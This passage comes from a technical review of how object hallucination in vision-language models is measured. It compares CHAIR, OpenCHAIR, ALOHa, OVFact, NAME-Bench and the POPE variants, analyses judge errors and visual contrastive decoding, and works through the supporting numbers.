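Uneven labelling could also create an apparent difference between frequent and rare objects. Suppose 90% of the objects a model mentions are present, whether frequent or rare, but the annotations include 95% of the frequent objects present and only 70% of the rare ones. The measured hallucination rates would be 14.5% and 37%. Automatic labelling carries the same risk if detectors are worse at finding rare objects. In 2019, Gupta and colleagues' standard detector had an average precision of 27.9 on frequent LVIS categories and 3.3 on rare ones. Oversampling images of rare categories in training narrowed the gap, with scores of 27.1 and 13.4. Detectors have improved greatly since, but a study that compares frequent and rare objects should still report its labelling errors for each group.

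LVIS's negative sets would allow a cleaner comparison, because annotators used the same procedure for every category to confirm that objects were absent. A POPE-style test could ask only about these absent objects and report the rate of false "yes" answers separately for rare, common and frequent categories. *CONCOR*'s multiple-choice questions on Open Images and Objects365 come close to this, but they don't separate rare categories from frequent ones.

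LVIS would have enough data for groups of categories, but not for single ones. If each category were confirmed absent from 1% of the 5,000 validation images, there would be about 50 questions per category. If a model wrongly answered "yes" to five of them, its true error rate on such questions could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Pooling 100 rare categories would give 5,000 questions and narrow the uncertainty to about one percentage point either way.

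Because LVIS draws its negative images at random, most questions built from them would be easy, such as whether a beach scene contains a waffle iron. Researchers would need to add questions about objects that are plausible but absent, such as a waffle iron in a kitchen, and have people confirm that the objects are absent. They could then test whether models falsely report rare objects in suitable scenes as often as they falsely report a chair beside a dining table.

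## Extracting and judging objects without a fixed list

A test built from LVIS's 1,203 categories would still miss a hallucinated object whose name isn't among them. Open-vocabulary scoring avoids this by accepting any object name a model produces. OpenCHAIR (Ben-Kish and colleagues), ALOHa (Petryk and colleagues) and *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) do this in different ways, and *OVFact* is meant for long captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) reports that no single measure has become standard, and that papers usually give the older CHAIR and POPE scores alongside more specific tests.

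To score a caption, the scorer has to find the phrases that name objects, decide which of them claim that an object is present, and check each claim against evidence about the image. Take this invented caption: "A woman in a purple shirt sits on a bench made for two people. Behind her is a painting of a ship, and possibly a bicycle." Suppose the photograph shows the woman, her purple shirt, the bench and the painting, with no bicycle and nobody else.

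The caption names seven objects but presents only four as being in the image, and all four are there. CHAIR would match "woman", "bench", "people", "ship" and "bicycle". Unless a human caption mentioned a boat or a bicycle, CHAIR would count the ship (as a boat) and the bicycle as hallucinated. CHAIRi would then be 2/5, or 40%, although the caption contains no false claims.

| Method | Finding objects | Deciding what is a claim | Evidence |
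|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Fixed word list | Every listed word counts | COCO's labels and five human captions |
| OpenCHAIR | Grammatical parser, concrete nouns only | Every remaining noun counts | The caption from which the image was generated |
| ALOHa | Language model | Drops objects marked as uncertain | Human captions and an object detector |
| OVFact | Language model | Every extracted object counts | Detection and segmentation models run on the image |

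### Finding the object phrases

OpenCHAIR's parser finds the nouns in a caption, and a concreteness filter removes abstract ones like "nostalgia". Some concrete nouns pass the filter but don't name objects in the scene. For example, captions often begin with "A photograph of", and the scorer would count the photograph as a hallucinated object. Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore added a short list of words to ignore, including "photo", "painting" and "portrait", so OpenCHAIR can't detect an invented painting on a wall.

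ALOHa extracts objects by prompting a language model, GPT-3.5, to list every visible object in the singular, with its adjectives, and to leave out things like light, sound and emotions. Because ALOHa keeps the adjectives, it can mark "purple shirt" as wrong even when the image contains a shirt. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) uses CCEval instead of CHAIR on Visual Genome images because CCEval similarly extracts objects with GPT.

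Language models seem to extract objects from captions well. Petryk and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's output by hand and found that it listed 98.6% of the objects in the captions, while 3.0% of the objects it listed weren't in the caption. For example, it once extracted "sun" from "sunny day". Koala, an open model, had an error rate of 5.1%.

Wysoczańska and colleagues marked the objects in 200 longer human-written descriptions. Gemma 2, another language model, extracted 97% of them. Matching against CHAIR's vocabulary found 28% in one half of the sample and 2% in the other, more detailed half. The 2% may be so low because the check required a match with the whole phrase, including adjectives. Both studies used text written by people, so extraction may be less accurate on a VLM's 300-word description.

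### Mentions that aren't claims

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* examines whether a caption that mentions an object also claims the object is present, a distinction most scorers ignore. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people without claiming that any are in the picture. The paper calls such mentions non-assertive and introduces NAME-Bench, a set of 25,497 object mentions from captions that five VLMs wrote for COCO images. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and labelled how the caption used the word, while COCO's object labels determined whether the object was present. A mention counts as hallucinated only if the caption asserts that the object is present and the object is absent.

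NAME-Bench divides non-assertive mentions into four subtypes. The last two columns give the share that CHAIR and THRONE count as hallucinations, as a range across the five models.

| Subtype | Why the caption names the object | Example | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Something in the scene is for it or waiting for it | "people waiting for the bus" | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Depictive | It appears only in a picture, logo or text | "a poster of a horse" | 36–52% | 58–66% |
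| Hedged | The caption marks it as uncertain | "possibly a remote control" | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Negation | The caption denies that it is there | "no cars are visible" | 30–68% | 0–14% |

CHAIR counts 46% to 54% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, and THRONE counts 48% to 55%. Most of the rest aren't counted because the object is in the picture. For example, the mention of people in "a bench for people" isn't counted when someone is sitting on the bench. THRONE's language models usually handle negations such as "no cars" correctly, but they treat a poster of a horse as a horse more often than CHAIR does.

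A larger language model helps only somewhat. Replacing THRONE's small models with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the share counted as hallucinated in the four newer VLMs' captions from 51% to 41%, but the share was still 50% for hedged mentions. THRONE's own rule, which requires all nine answers to agree, leaves 61% of these VLMs' non-assertive mentions unscored and also discards 22% of their real hallucinations.

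Non-assertive mentions are rare, but so are hallucinations in newer models. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* measured both rates on captions of 2,000 random images per model. The last column combines these rates with the shares that CHAIR counts:

| Model | Non-assertive, share of all mentions | Hallucinated, share of asserted mentions | Non-assertive, share of CHAIR's hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
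| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3% | 28.2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0% | 6.6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 8.9% | 28% |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 4.4% | 5.7% | 37% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five of every 100 mentions are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts about 2.5 of these as hallucinations. Of the other 95, about 6.3 are hallucinated, and CHAIR counts 4.3 of them. Non-assertive mentions therefore make up 2.5 of the 6.8 hallucinations that CHAIR reports. Counting non-assertive mentions as hallucinations made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5's score, but it accounts for a third of the errors that CHAIR reports in the newer models.

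Some of the objects counted as hallucinations in the table may actually be in the images. CHAIR counted only 64% to 74% of the newer models' hallucinated mentions as wrong, mainly because it also accepts objects that appear in the human captions. An object that someone described but COCO's annotators didn't label was probably there, so the newer models' true hallucination rates may be well below 6% to 9%.

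Two of the subtypes also depend on convention. Many people would answer "yes" if asked whether a picture of a horse poster contains a horse. "Possibly a bird" can be read as a weak claim, but a scorer that never penalises hedges would give a perfect score to a model that put "possibly" before every object. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* points out that if hedges count as full claims, a mitigation method could improve a model's score just by making it hedge less. Reporting hedged objects separately would avoid both problems.

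NAME-Bench covers only COCO's categories, but the distinction depends on the sentence rather than the object, so it also matters for open-vocabulary scorers. ALOHa partly accounts for it. Its prompt tells the language model to write "(possibly)" after an uncertain object, and the scorer then drops that object. For "fork or knife", the scorer keeps whichever alternative matches better. OpenCHAIR and OVFact have no such rule. For the invented caption, OpenCHAIR would probably check the people, the ship and the bicycle along with everything else.

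### OpenCHAIR: checking against the caption behind the image

OpenCHAIR gets round the shortage of labels by starting from text:

1. The language model Llama-2 rewrites COCO captions so that they feature different objects. The results with rare objects then serve as examples from which it writes new captions, such as one about a green emerald on a rock in a cave.
2. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, draws a picture for each caption. Ben-Kish and colleagues inspected the pairs and removed 3% of them, leaving about 5,000.
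3. The VLM under test captions the picture, and the parser extracts the objects.
4. Llama-2 reads the original caption, without seeing the picture, and outputs whether an image with that caption contains each object. The score is the number of "no" answers divided by the number of "yes" and "no" answers. Fewer than 2% of objects get any other answer, and the scorer ignores them.

The benchmark contains about 2,400 types of object, compared with COCO's eighty. More than half of these types appear at most three times, and 22% appear only once. The benchmark can therefore give an overall error rate across many unusual objects, but not a reliable rate for a single rare type, such as corkscrews.

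Ben-Kish and colleagues compared both metrics with human judgment, using 428 objects from each of four captioning models. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present objects that a metric marks as present and the share of hallucinated objects that it marks as hallucinated. The last two columns come from the detailed counts in the paper's appendix:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, CHAIR | Balanced accuracy, OpenCHAIR | Hallucinated according to people | Hallucinated according to OpenCHAIR |
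|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.844 | 0.945 | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| BLIP-Large | 0.774 | 0.944 | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| GIT-Base | 0.899 | 0.943 | 15.7% | 23.8% |
| OFA-Large | 0.810 | 0.930 | 11.0% | 21.3% |

The appendix swaps the names of BLIP-2 and BLIP-Large relative to the main results. The table uses the naming from the main results. That naming is also consistent with the two models' scores on the full benchmark.

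OpenCHAIR has higher balanced accuracy for all four models, but the two metrics make opposite kinds of error. Across the models, OpenCHAIR missed only two of 199 hallucinated objects, while CHAIR missed 14 of 45. But OpenCHAIR also flagged 167 of 1,513 present objects (11%) as hallucinated, compared with eight of 1,667 for CHAIR. Only 54% of the objects OpenCHAIR flagged were absent. CHAIR has higher plain accuracy, which counts each object once, at 98% to 99% compared with 89% to 91% for OpenCHAIR.

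CHAIR's figures are also less certain, because they are based on only 8 to 15 hallucinated objects per model. If CHAIR had detected one more of the 13 hallucinated objects in BLIP-2's captions, its balanced accuracy would have risen by almost four points. The comparison also uses ordinary COCO photographs for CHAIR but generated images for OpenCHAIR.

Most of OpenCHAIR's false alarms occur because a ten-word caption can't list everything that an image generator draws, a limitation that Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge. If the picture of the emerald also contains a pool of water and a VLM mentions it, Llama-2 has no evidence for the pool and may well output "no". The captioning models in the human check write a single short sentence, so they rarely go far beyond the original caption. A current VLM that writes a detailed paragraph would name many more objects that the caption leaves out,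 so the 11% would probably rise.

OpenCHAIR's synthetic images are a separate weakness. Ben-Kish and colleagues note that a model may behave differently on them than on photographs. For example, generated objects can be malformed, and scenes with unusual objects may look less natural than everyday ones. Most interest in hallucination concerns photographs, so a result on OpenCHAIR needs some confirmation on real images.

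### ALOHa: matching against human captions

ALOHa works with real photographs and uses several human captions and DETR, a detector trained on COCO's categories, as evidence. GPT-3.5 extracts objects from both the human captions and the model's caption. For each object in the human captions, the scorer adds a version without adjectives. If people wrote "white shirt", a model can write "shirt" without penalty, but "purple shirt" will match less well.

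A text-embedding model then turns each name into a vector and measures how similar two names are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model writes "A puppy chases a frisbee past a bench", and the evidence lists a dog, a frisbee and grass. With invented similarities:

| | dog | frisbee | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| frisbee | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.2 |
| bench | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.3** |

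The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs puppy with dog, frisbee with frisbee and bench with grass, for a total of 2.1. Each object's score is the similarity of its pair, and the caption's score is the lowest of these, 0.3, which correctly flags the bench as hallucinated. ALOHa doesn't need a synonym list, because "puppy" and "dog" are already similar enough.

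Wysoczańska and colleagues criticise the one-to-one rule because, when a caption names more objects than the evidence lists, ALOHa ignores the ones left over and can force unrelated names together. In one of their examples, "sunglasses" had to match "cell phone". Suppose the caption above also called the puppy "the animal", with a similarity of 0.6 to dog, 0.2 to frisbee and 0.4 to grass. The best pairing would match "animal" with grass and leave the bench unmatched. The caption would score 0.4 because of the animal, which is real, instead of the bench.

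Similarity in meaning to the human captions is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. ALOHa gave a high score to an "electric guitar" where the human captions had an acoustic one. It gave an accurate "cloudy sky" only 0.45 because the human captions didn't mention the sky's appearance. Petryk and colleagues treat scores of 0.5 or less as likely hallucinations when they discuss examples, so "cloudy sky" would count as an error.

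Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on three sets of captions. HAT contains 490 machine-written captions for COCO images, in which trained experts marked every unsupported word after crowd workers' labels weren't good enough. FOIL takes human captions for COCO images and replaces one object with a similar one, such as "bus" with "car". They built nocaps-FOIL the same way from captions in nocaps, whose images contain many objects outside COCO's list. Localisation accuracy is the percentage of faulty captions in which the metric flags an object that is actually wrong. Average precision measures how well the score separates faulty captions from correct ones.

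| Test set | Localisation, CHAIR | Localisation, ALOHa | Average precision, CHAIR | Average precision, ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7 | 20.3 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4 | 45.2 | 58.3 | 69.5 |
| FOIL | 79.0 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 61.4 |

ALOHa outperformed CHAIR in localisation by 13.6 points on HAT and 30.8 points on nocaps-FOIL. CHAIR did much better than ALOHa on the original FOIL set because all the replaced words are on its list. Within COCO's vocabulary, exact matching can still be the better tool, at least when a caption is short and swaps one listed object for another.

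The scores on HAT are low partly because its experts also marked wrong verbs, counts and adjectives, which neither metric is designed to find. They also had to mark any word that couldn't be confirmed from the picture, such as "smiling" for a child seen from behind. But even on nocaps-FOIL, where every error is a replaced object, the object ALOHa scored lowest was the wrong one more than half the time.

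### OVFact: looking for the object in the image

OVFact needs no captions written by people. Gemma 2 lists the objects in a VLM's description, and an open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT v2, searches the picture for each phrase. Detectors often miss stuff such as water, sky and concrete, so a segmentation model, OpenSeg, searches for the same phrases. An object counts as present if either model finds it. If *C* is the set of objects in the description and *G* the subset that the tools find, then:

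$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G|}{|C|}$$

Precision alone would reward a model for writing very little, so OVFact also measures coverage. The same tools search the picture for 2,792 names from Visual Genome, LVIS, Open Images and Objects365, which gives a set *R* of objects that the description could have mentioned. (Where good human captions exist, *R* can come from them instead.) Recall is the average similarity between each of these and the closest object in the description:

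$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max_{c \in C}\,\text{sim}(r,c)$$

Two names for one dog can both match "dog" under this formula, which avoids ALOHa's problem with the puppy and the animal. The final score combines precision and recall. The fixed list of 2,792 names affects only recall, so an invented object can lower precision even if its name is not on the list.

For the caption about the woman on the bench, the tools would probably find the painted ship and accept it. "People" might also pass, because the detector could match it to the woman. The tools would presumably find no bicycle and count it as hallucinated, since the method doesn't distinguish "possibly a bicycle" from "a bicycle".

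Wysoczańska and colleagues tested the search on the 200 human-written descriptions. The tools found 79% of the objects in one half and 72% in the other, which came from DOCCI, a dataset of very detailed descriptions. Without the segmentation model, those figures fell to 64% and 62%. Even with it, 21% to 28% of the objects in a careful human description would seem to be hallucinated. The tools have trouble with objects that are distant, partly hidden or very specific, so a model that describes small details correctly can score worse than one that mentions only obvious objects.

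This test used only descriptions that were presumably correct, so it doesn't show how often the tools confirm an object that isn't there. Such errors matter because a VLM and a detector can make the same mistake. If both identify a coat on a hook as a person, OVFact will accept the hallucination.

In a test against human preferences, people chose the more accurate of two VLMs' descriptions of the same DOCCI picture. OVFact's precision agreed with their choice 72.1% of the time and ALOHa's score only 48.6%, even though ALOHa had access to the human descriptions. The published percentages fit a total of about 72 comparisons, so OVFact's true agreement could plausibly be between 62% and 82%. Agreement also varied widely by model pair, from 91% for InstructBLIP against PaLI-5B to 50% for GPT-4V against InstructBLIP.

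### How a judge's errors enter the score

A language model or detector that decides whether an object is present acts as a judge, and its mistakes become part of the measured rate. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate, *s* the share of hallucinated objects that the judge flags, and *f* the share of present objects that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{measured rate} = h\,s + (1-h)\,f$$

Missing labels have the same effect as a judge with *s* = 1 and *f* equal to the share of objects without a label. In OpenCHAIR's human check, *s* was 99% and *f* was 11%. The table shows how those values change the measured rates of models with different true rates. The last column uses *f* = 28%, the share of correct objects in DOCCI's descriptions that OVFact's tools failed to find, and *s* = 1, which assumes that the tools flag every hallucination.

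| True rate | Measured, *f* = 11% | Share of flagged objects that are really present, *f* = 11% | Measured, *f* = 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6% | 31% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 50% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 15.4% | 68% | 31.6% |
| 2% | 12.8% | 84% | 29.4% |

As with missing labels, differences between models shrink, so a judge that was accurate enough to compare older models can become useless for comparing newer ones, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

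When *s* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$h = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

On the full OpenCHAIR benchmark, BLIP-2 scored 17.0% and BLIP-Large 19.2%, about an eighth higher. This correction lowers the rates to about 7% and 9%, which makes BLIP-Large's over a third higher. It assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' captions. In the human check, *f* was between 10% and 12% for all four models, but these models write in similar styles. A VLM that names more obscure objects would probably have a higher *f* and need its own correction.

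Some errors instead hide a hallucination. When GPT-3.5 extracted the evidence for one of ALOHa's examples, it added a "dining table" that no human caption mentioned. The captioning model's hallucinated "round wooden table" then matched it with a score of 0.74 and was counted as correct.

A judge's output can also change over time. Petryk and colleagues warn that a language model may give slightly different outputs for the same input, and that a company may change or withdraw the model. ALOHa scores published several years apart may therefore come from different judges.

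### Human checks of the judges

The human checks of OpenCHAIR and ALOHa evaluated Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* reports a check of GPT-4o in which two people relabelled 250 mentions. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's 90.9% of the time on average, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.8%). Hedged mentions were the hardest to classify, with 82.6% agreement on the subtype.

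The sample was mostly non-assertive mentions, with only 25 ordinary correct mentions and 25 hallucinated ones as controls. That is too few to rule out GPT-4o wrongly labelling ordinary mentions non-assertive, the error that matters most for the natural rates. If it mislabelled 2% of them, a model whose true share was 3% would appear to have 5%, and 50 controls could easily include no such error. LLaVA-1.5's captions give some reassurance, because GPT-4o labelled only 1.3% of their mentions non-assertive, so false labels can't exceed about 1.3% there. If the error rate is similar on the newer models' captions, their true shares are still at least 3%.

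*CLOSE* checked its image judgments with a second model, Claude Sonnet, which judged 60 of the objects again. Sonnet confirmed 17 of the 20 that both original passes had called absent. Among the 20 that both passes had judged present or on the boundary of a category, it called none absent, and among the 20 where the passes had disagreed or found a different sense of the word, it called three absent. Two models may make the same mistakes, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

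Estimating *f* precisely enough to correct a score takes a lot of human work. With about 400 present objects and an *f* of 11%, the estimate is uncertain by three percentage points either way, so a corrected rate of 7% could really be 4% or 10%. Narrowing the uncertainty to one point would take nearly 4,000 objects. When a judge rarely misses a hallucination, people can save work by checking only the objects it flags and counting those that are absent. For the four models in OpenCHAIR's check, they would have examined 364 objects instead of 1,712 and found 197 of the 199 hallucinations.

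## What the A-OKVQA and GQA versions of POPE test

Many papers report POPE scores on three datasets: COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. A-OKVQA's photographs come from COCO, and GQA's overlap with COCO's. For both of these versions, the labels for which objects are in each image came from a segmentation model rather than from people. Better scores on all three datasets are therefore limited evidence that a method works beyond COCO.

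POPE takes only the images from A-OKVQA and GQA and asks its usual yes-or-no questions about them. It doesn't use the difficult questions these datasets are known for. For *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers write questions that require outside knowledge, such as one where a model has to infer from a man's cart that he has trouble walking. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated questions about attributes and positions, such as whether a bowl is to the right of the green apple.

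A model can do well on a dataset's own questions and badly on its POPE version. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on both. LLaVA scored higher on A-OKVQA's own questions (50.5 against 38.7) but had a lower F1 on the POPE version (66.6 against 72.5), where it answered "yes" over 99% of the time.

### How the three-dataset table became standard

Li and colleagues built the A-OKVQA and GQA versions to show that POPE could be used on images without object labels. They used SEEM, a model that divides an image into regions and names them, to label images from both datasets and from COCO, then wrote questions from those labels. They treated the results as a check on automatic labelling and used COCO's human labels for their main evaluation.

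Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, compared the versions in one table. They used human labels for COCO and SEEM's labels for the other two datasets. Each dataset has 500 images, with six questions per image in each of three settings, for a total of 27,000 questions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reported results on the same three datasets a few months later. Wizwand's *object hallucination* page, which collects benchmark results, now has a separate leaderboard for the average across the three.

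Such an average gives the SEEM-labelled questions two-thirds of the weight, but not everyone uses it. The *POPE* page of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope describes the benchmark as based on COCO images, so two papers that each report a "POPE score" may have used different questions and different kinds of labels.

### Where the photographs come from

Schwenk and colleagues took all of A-OKVQA's images from COCO's 2017 release, partly because COCO has many cluttered scenes. For the training and validation sets, they kept only images with more than three labelled objects, the same threshold Li and colleagues used to choose images for the original POPE. The A-OKVQA version therefore tests models on much the same kind of photograph as the COCO version.

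GQA's images come from Visual Genome, except for about 5,000 that Hudson and Manning added for the test set. According to Leng and colleagues, POPE uses the datasets' development sets, so its GQA images should all be from Visual Genome. *Visual Genome* describes its 108,249 images as also belonging to COCO, whereas Hudson and Manning describe them as coming from "COCO and Flickr". The descriptions may differ because COCO's creators collected 328,000 photographs but the 2017 release contains only 164,000, so an image could belong to the original collection without being in the release.

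Researchers can check the overlap because the metadata described in Visual Genome's *api readme* has a field for each image's COCO number. Even GQA images without a COCO number are likely to be similar everyday photographs, since COCO's images also came from Flickr. Neither version tests models on X-rays, drawings, satellite images or other pictures unlike COCO's.

### What SEEM can name

A-OKVQA and GQA both have some object annotations, although Leng and colleagues write that they used SEEM because the datasets have no ground-truth ones. A-OKVQA's training and validation images have COCO's human labels, which Schwenk and colleagues used to count the objects. GQA comes with descriptions of each image's objects, attributes and relations, which Hudson and Manning cleaned up into 2,690 classes. These classes include background such as grass and clouds, but the POPE version of GQA doesn't use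 them.

The names in the SEEM versions depend on the list SEEM chooses from. *Segment Everything Everywhere All at Once*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, describes SEEM as working in an "open-set fashion", meaning it isn't tied to a fixed set of categories. Someone still has to supply candidate names for the regions, though, and Li and colleagues' paper doesn't list them.

The most likely list is COCO's panoptic one, which *SegGPT* (2023) describes as having 80 "things" and 53 kinds of "stuff". UCF's *Paper 10 Evaluating Object Hallucination in LVLMs*, a set of university slides, describes SEEM's role in POPE as panoptic segmentation. The instructions for the code that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) released also include a sample question about a tree, which is on the panoptic list but not among the eighty object categories. This is weak evidence, because the sample may only illustrate the file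 format. Counting the distinct names in the released question files would settle which list was used.

If SEEM did use the panoptic list, about 40% of the names it could give objects are outside the eighty categories. The questions could then also cover walls, snow, mirrors and curtains, but the list would add no animals, vehicles or musical instruments, and few rare objects of any kind.

The list would also change what the popular setting tests. Its questions are mostly about people, chairs, cars and dining tables when people supply the labels, but with SEEM's labels, common background such as trees, sky and walls would probably replace some of these. Li and colleagues' code counts how often each object appears, and how often objects appear together, only in the images selected for the test. An object found in 1% of 500 images would appear in five, too few to estimate reliably which other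 objects it usually appears with.

### The same dataset with different labels

Li and colleagues also ran SEEM on COCO, which makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the labels with the effect of changing the dataset. The table shows results for the adversarial setting. Half the questions are about present objects, so the share of absent objects that get a "yes" can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall:

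$$\text{false "yes" rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

| Model | Measure | COCO, human labels | COCO, SEEM | A-OKVQA, SEEM | GQA, SEEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | F1 | 78.45 | 71.96 | 73.75 | 72.39 |
| | "Yes" for present objects | 93% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| | "Yes" for absent objects | 45% | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | F1 | 71.37 | 62.70 | 65.24 | 61.83 |
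| | "Yes" for present objects | 83% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| | "Yes" for absent objects | 50% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

On COCO, F1 fell by 6.5 points for InstructBLIP and 8.7 points for MiniGPT-4 when SEEM's labels replaced the human ones. Among the three versions labeled by SEEM, the scores differ by at most 1.8 points for InstructBLIP and 3.4 points for MiniGPT-4. The source of the labels therefore mattered more than the dataset. InstructBLIP had trained on A-OKVQA, which could have affected its score on that version.

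Li and colleagues attribute the drop on COCO to SEEM's finer-grained output, which they say makes the questions harder. Labelling errors could also explain the drop, since SEEM may miss objects or report ones that aren't there.

Neither kind of error explains the results for both models. Objects that SEEM missed should raise both models' false "yes" rates, but MiniGPT-4's fell by ten points. InstructBLIP's rose from 45% to 71%. Missed objects alone could explain that rise only if more than half of the supposedly absent objects were in the pictures, assuming the model still answers "yes" for 93% of present objects and 45% of absent ones. Objects that SEEM reported by mistake should lower the share of "yes" answers for objects labeled as present. That share fell by 19 points for MiniGPT-4 but rose by three for InstructBLIP.

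The two models' F1 scores fell for opposite reasons. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for many more absent objects, while MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" less often overall and missed many objects that were present. The change in object names may explain part of this. InstructBLIP may be more likely to answer "yes" when asked about a wall or pavement, and MiniGPT-4 less likely. The two COCO tests may also have used different images.

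Overlapping names could add to InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers. COCO's panoptic list has separate entries for "dining table" and "table", and for "banana" and "fruit". If SEEM labels a banana but no region as "fruit", the adversarial setting could ask whether there is fruit in the image and count "no" as the right answer. A correct "yes" would then be marked wrong, and a model that answers "yes" as often as InstructBLIP would lose the most points this way.

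The human labels aren't perfect either. For COCO, the instructions for POPE's code refer to CHAIR's scripts, which collect objects from outlines and captions. If the POPE labels include objects from captions, they may share some of CHAIR's errors.

The effect also depends on how the absent objects are chosen. When they are chosen at random, the paper reports the same F1 for InstructBLIP on COCO, 89.29, with SEEM's labels as with human ones. That appears to be a copying error, because the model's published precision and recall with SEEM's labels give an F1 of 87.8. The real drop was therefore about 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 in both the popular setting, which uses common objects, and the adversarial setting, which uses objects that fit the scene.

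Researchers could separate these explanations with existing data. People have checked A-OKVQA's training and validation images for all eighty COCO categories. Comparing SEEM's labels with theirs would show how often SEEM is wrong about those categories. Reporting scores separately for names outside those categories would then show whether models do worse on background or on questions with bad labels.

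### When gains agree across the versions

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the method that Leng and colleagues tested, runs the model on the original image and on a copy covered in random noise. The noisy copy forces the model to rely more on its expectations, so VCD favours answers that the original image supports more strongly than the noisy copy does. If *v* is the original image, *v′* the noisy copy, *x* the prompt and *y* a possible next token, the new probabilities are:

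$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v,x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v',x)\big]$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. Leng and colleagues set α to 1, which doubles the original image's logits and subtracts those of the noisy copy. Suppose the logit for "yes" is one point higher than the logit for "no" with the original image and three points higher with the noisy one. The combined difference is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so "no" becomes the more likely answer. If the noisy image favours neither answer, the difference doubles to two points and "yes" becomes more likely than before.

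VCD improved accuracy for all three models on all three versions in every setting, but the gains varied by version, which an average across the versions would hide. Averaged over the settings, Qwen-VL gained 5.0 points on GQA, 3.0 on COCO and 2.2 on A-OKVQA, while LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.3 on COCO, 2.2 on GQA and 1.9 on A-OKVQA.

The gains are also a poor measure of hallucination. The table shows results for the adversarial setting, with ordinary decoding before each arrow and VCD after it. The false "yes" rates come from the same formula as before.

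| Model | Version | Accuracy | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 79.0% → 80.9% | 15% → 22% |
| | A-OKVQA | 74.0% → 75.0% | 30% → 37% |
| | GQA | 75.1% → 76.1% | 29% → 37% |
| Qwen-VL | COCO | 82.3% → 84.3% | 8% → 14% |
| | A-OKVQA | 79.6% → 81.3% | 20% → 25% |
| | GQA | 75.5% → 80.0% | 20% → 24% |
| InstructBLIP | COCO | 75.8% → 79.6% | 27% → 20% |
| | A-OKVQA | 70.7% → 74.3% | 44% → 38% |
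| | GQA | 70.6% → 75.1% | 43% → 36% |

With VCD, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL reported absent objects more often on all three versions. Their accuracy still rose because they also confirmed more of the objects that were present. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this was the main source of the two models' F1 gains. Only InstructBLIP reported absent objects less often, and it did so on all three versions.

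Part of VCD's gain may come from the choice of baseline. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with ordinary sampling, in which a model picks its answer at random according to its probabilities and so sometimes gives an unlikely one. VCD discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's original probability, which alone could prevent some wrong answers on any set of yes-or-no questions. Comparing VCD with a model that always picks its most likely answer would help separate this effect from the effect of the noisy image.

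A model can score about the same on all three versions while hardly using the image. In Li and colleagues' tests with SEEM's labels, the original LLaVA's F1 in the adversarial setting was 66.38 on COCO, 66.65 on A-OKVQA and 66.38 on GQA. It answered "yes" to more than 99% of the questions on each, so its scores were close to the 66.7 that a model would get by always answering "yes".

A gain on all three versions makes it less likely that a method works only on one sample of 500 images or only with COCO's human labels. The gain should include a lower false "yes" rate on each version, not just higher average accuracy. The versions provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of image, because their photographs are so similar, and even less about rare objects, because a question can only name something on SEEM's list.

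## Whether internal signals of hallucination hold outside COCO's categories

Researchers have mostly found internal signals of hallucination by studying captions of COCO images with CHAIR's labels. Such a signal could depend on COCO's photographs, its eighty categories, or the type of error, since CHAIR labels only invented objects.

Each possibility needs its own test, because a detector could pass any one test and fail the others. A test with new images uses new photographs of the familiar categories. A test with new categories uses objects that nobody tuned the detector on, such as guitars. A test with new kinds of error might check whether the detector catches wrong colours or positions.

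### How the signals work

The signals below give a score to each object word, usually at its first token. Two of them use attention. SVAR (summed visual attention ratio), from the study of middle layers by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, adds up the attention that a word places on the image:

$$\text{SVAR} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(l,h)}(t,i)$$

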